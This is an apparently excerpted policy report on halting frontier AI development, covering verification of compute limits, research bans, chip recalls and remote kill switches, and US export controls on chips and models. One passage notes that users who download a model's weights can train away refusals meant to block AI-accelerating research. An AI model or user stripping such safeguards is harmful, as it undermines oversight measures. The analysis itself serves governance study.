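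To enforce the limit, each state would set up an agency with the power to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, which may be few enough to track. They also suggest paying researchers to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists. Barnett thinks that a halt of more than a few months would need at least some restrictions of this kind.

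Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". American law has a precedent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. But nobody knows whether that rule is compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best chance to find out came in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on teaching better ways to train a neural network would reach far more people than nuclear secrecy does, and much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks.

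The ban's scope would also be hard to define. A method that makes a medical model learn from fewer examples may do the same for a chatbot. Safety researchers would face this problem too, because some of them study general-purpose models by training new ones.

Small research projects could also be hard to detect. A large secret project needs chips and well-known people, which both leave traces, but a small group working on a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to cooperate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technical readiness of limits on computation as high, but that of a ban on algorithmic research as only medium, meaning the ban would take significant effort to put into practice.

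The restrictions could still slow progress a good deal without catching every violator, because most researchers obey the law and an idea spreads slowly if nobody may publish or fund it. The restrictions offer much weaker protection against a single breakthrough. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A discovery of that size by one group working in secret would be enough to undermine the limits.

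### Post-training and inference

A limit on training is easiest to apply when a model's abilities come mostly from one very large training run. They depend less on a single run now than they did in 2023. Epoch AI (2025) found that OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used less training computation than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training is meant to deal with this, but it applies to each run individually. The articles on training contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore improve an old model through a series of runs below 10²² FLOP, none of which needs approval. Negotiators could close this gap by requiring a count of all the computation used to train a model since the agreement began, although someone would have to keep an honest record for every copy.

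Inference is harder to fit into the design. Many recent models can solve harder problems if they run for longer, but the agreement does not count the extra computation as training because it leaves the weights unchanged. Barnett says that dangerous amounts of inference might need so many chips that only large sites could run it, and inspectors would already be watching those. But the inspectors would then have to look at what the models were doing, which is more intrusive than checking that nobody is training one.

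The most worrying use of inference is AI research. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models available at the time were not obviously good enough at research to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looks less secure now. According to Globaia, METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's work between August and October 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and it guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. The models mostly assist people and cannot yet make the most important contributions alone.

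If AI systems could do all the work of AI research, interviews with human researchers would reveal little. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI capable of rapidly improving its own software could become extremely powerful without more hardware. A limit on chips or FLOP would then offer little protection. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* offers some evidence against such rapid improvement. In it, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computation to develop and test. A halt would deny that computation to AI systems as well as to people.

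Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers instruct their models to refuse to help with research that would speed up AI. A company can easily do this with models it runs on its own servers. But users who download a model's weights can often train the refusal away, and Barnett and colleagues rate the methods for preventing this as low in readiness. An agreement signed today would therefore probably need some monitoring of inference from the start, which Scher and colleagues had hoped early action would make unnecessary.

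### Getting into a halt, and out of it

Scher and colleagues describe six stages, as an illustration of how the two governments might build up to the full agreement:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems each year and announce major training runs in advance.
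3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment and on other problems, such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. The world builds superintelligence, once it knows how to do so safely.

MIRI's *Summary* argues that political will often appears suddenly, such as after a crisis or a near miss, and that the early stages would prepare governments for such a moment. But no limit binds anyone before the fourth stage, so a company could train a dangerous model before then, and Barnett notes that nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted.

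Another objection to the sixth stage is that chips and ideas would pile up during a halt and cause a sudden jump when it ended. Over three years, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter would grow 16-fold if it kept doubling every nine months. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, each operation would be worth 27 times as much. By this rough calculation, developers could then train with about 430 times the effective computation they have now, and they might use it all at once. This figure is probably too high, because companies would buy fewer chips if they could not train new models and some algorithmic progress depends on large runs. Even a tenth of it, though, would be a bigger jump than developers have ever made in a single year.

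The objection is serious for a simple pause on training, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, although one that short would leave little time for ideas or chips to accumulate. Under MIRI's design, research restrictions would slow the accumulation of ideas, and the council could cap yearly AI chip production at a level that replaces old chips and allows modest growth. But the cap is optional, and both governments would have to agree to it. Barnett also expects that some states would stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming.

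Barnett and colleagues describe a stricter alternative, a moratorium on making AI chips. Rivals could verify compliance fairly easily because chip factories are large and few, and far fewer chips would accumulate. The moratorium would also deprive hospitals, businesses and other users of new chips to run models that are already allowed.

How a halt ends matters as much as what accumulates during it. Under MIRI's plan, governments would lift the restrictions only after years of success in alignment research, and development would resume in an internationally monitored project. Governments could then raise the limit in steps and stop if something went wrong. They would not have that control if the halt collapsed. Colossus 2 has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s, and if all its chips worked on one run, it could repeat Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

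## Recalling chips that have already been sold

If governments banned all sales of AI chips, the chips already in data centres would keep working, generally for several years. Plans for a halt therefore usually include a recall, which brings chips already sold back under government or treaty control. Recalls range from letting owners keep their chips while inspectors monitor how they use them to having governments buy the chips and destroy them.

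### How many chips there are

Companies had bought 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were already running, if a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, as Epoch AI assumes.

The stock has grown quickly since then. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. This was 65.5% of the five main designers' total, so together they shipped about 4.5 million. If quarterly sales kept doubling about every nine months, buyers had received about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

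*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) supports a similar estimate. It reports that just over 60 very large sites account for about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI computing power in use, which implies a total of 44 million in July. This estimate is rougher because some of those sites were still under construction. Forty million is a reasonable working figure. At the current growth rate, more than four-fifths of that computing power would be less than two years old, so little of it will wear out soon.

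### Finding them

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, set out the basic duties in Article V of their draft treaty, and the MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues largely repeats them. Each state would have 120 days to locate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored site. The state would also submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and connections, and update it every 90 days.

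*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines chips as a cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would count. Owners could not split up a cluster or rotate its chips between sites to stay below the limit.

Scher and colleagues describe in an appendix how officials could draw up the inventory. Everyone with a large enough cluster would have to report it. Officials would compare those reports with several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If a chip appeared in the sales records but not in any report, investigators could start from the buyer's name. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records instead of all of them.

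Intelligence agencies would look for unreported sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s usually has a large footprint, its own substation and a visible heat signature. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which draw similar amounts of power and could hide a data centre. These methods work poorly for clusters of under 1,000 chips, so officials would depend more on whistleblowers, undercover purchases and interviews with the technicians who install servers and cooling to find them.

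The appendix starts with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to locate it | What happens to the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | They usually stay, under monitoring |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | They stay if the site can be secured |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | They move to a secured site |
| 16 to 100 | Two years | They move to a secured site |
| Under 16 | No deadline | Owners may keep them unmonitored |

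The two-year search is longer than the 120-day deadline in Article V. A state could miss the deadline without having hidden anything, and a state that was hiding chips could blame the difficulty of the search. Negotiators could avoid this by writing the staged deadlines into the treaty. The early stages matter most because a small number of sites hold most of the world's AI chips.

### Paying owners

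Payment would encourage owners to come forward, especially those with chips that officials might never find. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them into monitored sites. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody secretly repairs and uses them.

A plan from April 2026 would go much further and dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced AI chips. Governments would buy out the companies involved and pay for chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above the market price. A high price might draw in chips from the black market, but it would also give people a reason to acquire more before the buyback began. To prevent this, sellers would need to prove they owned the chips before a cut-off date, which smugglers would probably struggle to do.

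Buying 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $1 trillion at the price Epoch AI uses, $25,000 per H100, or $1.2 trillion with a 20% premium. The 72% of computing power that has gone to the United States would account for about $860 billion of the $1.2 trillion.

That estimate is probably high for the chips alone, because many of them cost less for the same computing power. Epoch AI's prices work out at about $9,500 per H100-equivalent for AMD's MI300X and under $4,500 for Google's TPU v6e, although the TPU figure is what Google pays its supplier. At an average of $10,000, the whole stock would cost $480 billion, including the same premium. Buying complete data centres would cost much more. Amazon's site in New Carlisle cost about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the world's sites would cost $2 trillion before any premium.

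Delaying a recall adds to its cost because more chips are sold in the meantime. Blackwood (2026) reports in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in one quarter. At that rate, a year of sales comes to about $430 billion.

Most of the money from a full buyout would go to the five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. Little would go to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five leading AI developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well under half of those then running, so a full buyout would pay mostly for chips these developers weren't using. This is a good reason to monitor most chips instead, and to reserve buyouts for small owners and for chips that officials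 can't trace.

### Moving, guarding and destroying

Neither draft would require governments to take ownership of the chips. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website explain that a large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster would have to send the chips to a larger site but could keep using them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

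Moving the chips could take longer than finding them because the new sites would need so much power. An H100 draws 700 watts, so with cooling and other equipment, every million H100s moved would need about 1.4 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the New Carlisle data center. Governments would probably have to guard many medium-sized clusters where they are at first.

Under the treaty drafts, states would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so inspectors could watch. If inspectors at a declared site could not tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the operator would have to turn them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

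Destruction needs supervision too, because a state could otherwise claim to have scrapped chips it had hidden. Both drafts count a broken chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, and forbid the resale of its parts without permission. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its large clusters.

Guarding chips preserves their value and lets a government reverse the decision, but a government that breaks its promises could still use them. Destroying them removes that danger but also prevents every permitted use, from medical research to ordinary office software. Scher and colleagues think that concentrating chips in monitored sites is the only feasible alternative to destroying them for now, because today's chips have no secure way to report what they are doing.

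### What an incomplete recall would leave outside

No recall would find every chip. The following table assumes a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed:

| Share missed | H100-equivalents outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP, if all worked together | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 1.7 hours | 36 days |
| 5% | 2 million | 21 minutes | 7 days |

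A shortfall of 1% is quite plausible. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, or 0.25% to 2.5% of this stock.

The table shows the worst case, in which all the missing chips are in one place. A 1% shortfall is 400,000 chips, which together would need over half a gigawatt and would be hard to hide. If the same chips were split into 25,000 clusters of 16, each cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The most worrying cases lie in between. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that intelligence agencies can probably find, could break the training limit in three days, although it would need about four years to repeat Grok 4. The missing 400,000 chips could supply 40 such sites. The success of a recall therefore depends more on whether anyone can gather the missing chips together than on how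 many are missing.

### Seizure and export law

The Fifth Amendment forbids the US government to take private property for public use without just compensation. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this rule protects movable goods as well as land. Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. It usually excludes lost profits. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned in wartime, the Court also excluded the rise in price caused by the government's own demand.

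The law therefore requires no premium, and a company could lose much more than it received. Lawyers would probably argue over the valuation date, because a ban on large training runs would itself lower the chips' value. The president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without that authority, even during the Korean War.

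Compensation is less certain if owners keep their chips. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) the Court held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking of the land, and that judges should weigh the circumstances. Courts might apply the same reasoning to a temporary order to switch off chips. Permanent inspectors are a harder case. In 2021 the Court ruled that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, but it made an exception for ordinary safety inspections. It is unclear whether that exception would cover Chinese officials who watch an American data centre around the clock.

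American courts cannot order the seizure of a chip in another country, but American export rules still apply to many chips abroad. They cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because the design and production rely on American technology. The owner may need a licence to re-export such a chip to a third country or to transfer it to another user in the same country. The rules also forbid others to buy, use or repair a chip that they know was involved in a violation.

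These powers can keep a chip where it is and make it harder to maintain, but they do not generally let Washington demand the return of a lawfully exported chip unless the licence included that condition. Refusing spare parts, repairs and software updates would put pressure on the owner, but the chips could run for years without them, and China has an informal repair trade. A recall abroad would therefore require the host government to pass and enforce its own law.

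### Switching chips off remotely

A remote switch would seem to avoid much of this work. Zuhair's *The US Could Tackle NVIDIA AI Chip Smuggling To China* describes a proposal by Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, for exported chips to carry a tracking mechanism and stop working if their user had no proper licence. Officials can track a chip without being able to disable it, but Foster's proposal included both.

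Such a switch would do little to control chips that have already been sold, because they were built without one and their owners could refuse an update that added it. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with important security patches, which might persuade ordinary companies to install it but would not stop a determined state from refusing. According to the notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, reliable controls would take two to five years to develop. Adding them to old chips might then take another one or two years if officials already knew where the chips were.

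If a chip stops only when it receives a signal, its owner can keep it running by disconnecting it from the network. A chip that needs a new permit every few weeks would stop by itself without one, but a mistake or dispute could then shut down a hospital or bank that relies on it.

Nvidia opposes kill switches. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that they would create a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. This objection is serious because AI agents can now find software flaws, and an attacker who stole the switch's keys could disable thousands of sites at once. A few days before Reber made his argument, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. A switch under American control would give Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei, whose chips Washington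 could not turn off.

Shared control could reduce the distrust. The MIRI draft would let its Executive Council disable chips if nobody could verify that their owners were complying, but the United States and China could each veto a decision to disable its own chips. Scher and colleagues mention two ways around this. Each country could hold a switch for the other's clusters, or new chips could need regular approval from several governments. Either would strongly deter cheating, but it would also let each government cripple part of the other's economy in an unrelated crisis.

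### Where a recall is weakest

States that refuse to take part could keep far more chips than participating states would ordinarily fail to collect. About 18% of the world's AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China, so if only those two carried out a recall, some 7 million H100-equivalents would remain outside it. Many of these chips are in countries friendly to the United States, which could be persuaded to join, and the rest are spread over many owners. Members of the agreement could stop selling chips to countries that refuse, but that would not remove the chips already there.

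Small clusters are a problem even in countries that cooperate. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, more than most hobbyists would spend but affordable for a small company. The drafts call only for "reasonable efforts" by states to notice when someone gathers loose chips into a larger cluster. Measuring clusters in H100-equivalents, which ignore memory, leaves another gap. Someone could own more than 100 H20s and stay below the limit, although the H20's fast memory makes it much better at inference than its arithmetic speed suggests.

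Consumer graphics cards make the boundary even harder to draw. The best ones are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and Nvidia also sells desktop processors for AI that come closer. The 40 million total excludes consumer cards because Epoch AI's sales figures cover only dedicated AI chips from the five main designers. Both drafts allow the definition of an AI chip to include other hardware that people can repurpose, but leave the details to a technical annex. Officials could identify data-centre chips by their large high-bandwidth memory, which gaming cards lack. Exempting gaming cards in this way is reasonable for now, because they exchange data too slowly for efficient large-scale training. Better methods of distributed training would weaken the case for this exemption.

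New production could undo a recall within months. If sales have kept growing at the recent pace, designers now ship about 9 million H100-equivalents a quarter, more than four times as many as a recall would miss if it fell 5% short. The drafts would require inspectors to track each chip from the factory to a declared site, and would halt production wherever inspectors could not do this.

The April 2026 plan would instead close the factories that make the most advanced chips, along with their suppliers. Rebuilding the supply chain might take over a decade, so a later government could not easily reverse the closures. Supporters say this would protect against a sudden return to the AI race. They also argue that removing the hardware would avoid the mass surveillance that governments might otherwise adopt as dangerous AI became cheaper to build, though they accept that officials might still have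 to watch people who had worked in the chip industry.

The plan does not specify how much of TSMC would have to close. TSMC's most advanced lines also make processors for phones and laptops, so closing them would affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. If they stayed open, inspectors would have to make sure they produced no AI chips. Monitored production looks like the better first step because it would keep ordinary electronics and permitted AI services supplied, and governments could still close the factories later if monitoring failed.

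## How American chip export controls work

American export rules already govern where most of the world's AI chips may go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. They are mainly meant to keep China's armed forces and technology companies from getting the computing power to train and run the most advanced AI. A halt would need some of the same tools, such as a legal definition of an AI chip and a way to check buyers, but the current rules don't limit how fast American developers can grow.

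### One order, step by step

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company orders 1,000 H200s for a data centre in Johor. The H200 is an Nvidia chip that does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but has more memory. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, so the chips could reach Malaysia without passing through the United States.

US export rules also cover many chips made abroad, through the foreign direct product rule. A product made abroad falls under the rules if it comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does. All the leading chip factories depend on such equipment. The version of the rule for advanced computing chips covers every destination in the world, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest changes. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements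 to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in December 2024, extended the same approach to more chipmaking equipment and introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory.

The seller then classifies the chip. BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H200 peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, so the TPP is the same. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is in the most strictly controlled class. Weaker chips can also need a licence if they pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, since a buyer could otherwise build a powerful cluster out of many small chips.

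Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 contains those under an American arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to D:5 countries, to two other groups that include the Gulf states and, since 19 November 2026, to Malaysia and four other countries.

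The seller must also find out who will own and use the chips. Sales to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China require a licence, wherever the company builds. Sales to a data centre also require one if the seller knows the centre will rent a lot of computing power to such companies. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by failing to ask obvious questions.

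If no exemption covers the sale, the seller applies to BIS for a license, and BIS consults the Defense, State and Energy departments. Depending on the type of case, the policy is to presume refusal, presume approval or judge each application on its merits.

The same 1,000 chips would get different treatment with other buyers:

| Buyer and site | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| American company, Texas | No |
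| German company, Frankfurt, with European customers | No |
| German company, Frankfurt, renting all the chips to Chinese firms | Yes, because of the customers |
| Malaysian company, Johor | Yes, since 19 November 2026 |
| American company, Johor, with few Chinese customers | No, but someone must file monthly reports |
| Chinese company, Frankfurt | Yes, because of its headquarters |
| Chinese company, Shanghai | Yes, and officials judge each case |

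### From 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that had both high computing speed and fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which had slower links but about the same computing speed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. A year after the first controls, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one based on total processing performance (TPP), which ended sales of both chips to China. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below a limit of 2,400.

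In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published a much broader scheme, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. About 18 close allies would have been able to buy chips freely. Most other countries would have had a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027, although companies that met security standards could have bought more. Countries under arms embargoes would have received none. The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them.

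The limits never took effect. Chip companies and many allied governments objected to them, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. BIS repealed most of it only in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that for those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts were still valid.

### Selling older chips to China

The Trump administration has treated chip sales to China partly as something to bargain over. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that selling the H20 chip there now required a licence, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. Few sales followed, because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

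The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks of Indiana sponsored, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before they could get a licence to sell to China. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the dispute over the bill. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made, so each chip sold to China would mean one fewer for other customers. Nvidia replied that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" and that H20 sales didn't reduce its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund answered that the same factories make H20s and those other products. Congress left the bill out of that year's defence law, but a milder version of the idea survived.

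In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. BIS put the decision into law in January 2026 with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now judge applications for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X pass both tests. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The conditions in the Federal Register include these:

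- exports must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American users;
- the buyer must screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users;
- every shipment must go through a step in the United States before export.

The last of these sends chips made in Taiwan to an American testing laboratory on their way to China, which lets the government charge a 25% tariff (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). A tariff on imports looks legally safer than the H20 arrangement's share of export revenue, which was open to challenge because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications. Some commentators still see the tariff as an illegal payment for a licence, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence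 isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

Washington approved far more chips for China than arrived there. By 11 May, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs on 21 applications, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

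Beijing was by then the main obstacle. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under Chinese import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in. These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 chips,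 and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Perhaps most of the chips in Hong Kong are unsold, or one of the reports is wrong.

The Trump administration and Congress disagree about further limits on chip exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further limits on the older chips were needed. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports that Banks had secured a place for his act in the Senate's defence bill in July. A House bill of the same name would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block large arms sales. The negotiated defence bill, released on 8 December, includes the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

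### The rule on remote computing

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could legally rent the same chip in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

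The new 132-page rule took effect on 19 November. Officials skipped the usual round of public comment beforehand, though people can comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The rule came while US officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, over possible diversion of chips.

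The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The same requirement applies if the data centre starts serving such customers years after it bought the chips, but its owner or operator must then get the licence. Building the chips into a foreign-made server doesn't avoid the rule. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts are usually exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here.

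Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Officials will judge applications case by case. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS considers them less of a threat. This exemption could be hard to police, because the same chips can also train language models, and an operator would have to know what its customer is using them for.

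A second part of the rule requires a licence for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS also threatens to impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. A third part makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to show TSMC and other manufacturers that their advanced chips are not AI chips.

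The limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,800. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, so they would take 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft agreement would ban training. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about five months, but repeating Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. The rule can therefore keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips at one site to train a frontier model, but they could still rent enough to train models that MIRI's proposal would ban.

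The limit also applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, not to each customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators who don't know about one another. If it used them all for one training run, the sites might count as linked, but someone would have to notice. Tang and Tran report that, for this reason, some experts in their working group would set a threshold about ten times lower than the run they wanted to catch. They warn that lower thresholds would mean closer monitoring of ordinary researchers and start-ups.

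The rule also seems to have a gap for Chinese customers of data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over cloud services.

### Export controls on models

In mid-2026 the government applied export controls to AI models as well as chips. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials had decided its capabilities were similar. Nolan describes the government's decisions as having few rules and little transparency.

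Export law is harder to apply to AI models than to chips. The Diffusion Rule's category for model weights covered the file containing them, which users of a closed model never receive. They send requests to the company's servers, and BIS had long treated most remote use of software as outside its rules. But BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with the H20. American law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a restriction can affect a company's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad.

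The suspension is the closest thing so far to an official halt on a frontier model, and it needed no new statute. It was much narrower than the halts campaigners want, because export law controls who receives a technology. A company can keep training better models while it waits for permission to offer its previous one. The November rule removed the category for model weights, which leaves companies with less guidance on when officials might impose another suspension.

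### Whether the controls slow China

Export controls have most clearly affected China's computing power, which is about a seventh of that of the United States. The controls can't explain the whole gap, because Chinese companies also spend less than their American rivals. Huawei's small output is better evidence of their effect, because the controls directly caused its shortage of memory and its reliance on old production equipment. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory may therefore matter more in the long run than those on finished chips.

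Beijing is now responsible for some of the gap. The H200s reportedly in Hong Kong would add around 15% to the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that have gone to China. Tang and Tran say that just under a million H200s would be more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If they are right, the H200s in Hong Kong also exceed a year's domestic production of comparable chips.

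The gap between the models is much smaller. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If the computation in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year, a country with a seventh of the computing power should be about 14 months behind. The comparison is crude, because companies don't put a fixed share of a country's chips into their largest run. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up much of their disadvantage with better algorithms, training on the outputs of American models, and chips they rent or smuggle. Brookings also points to GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that relied entirely on Chinese chips and that Brookings considers similar to American models at coding.

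The computing gap could matter more in the future. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, a company with more chips can in effect employ more researchers. China would also need chips to offer its models to hundreds of millions of users, even if it had trained them cheaply.

Critics argue that the controls shut American companies out of the Chinese market and push China to build replacements. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, or 13% of its revenue. So far it has found other buyers, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its revenue in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Lost sales would hurt more if chip supply caught up with demand.

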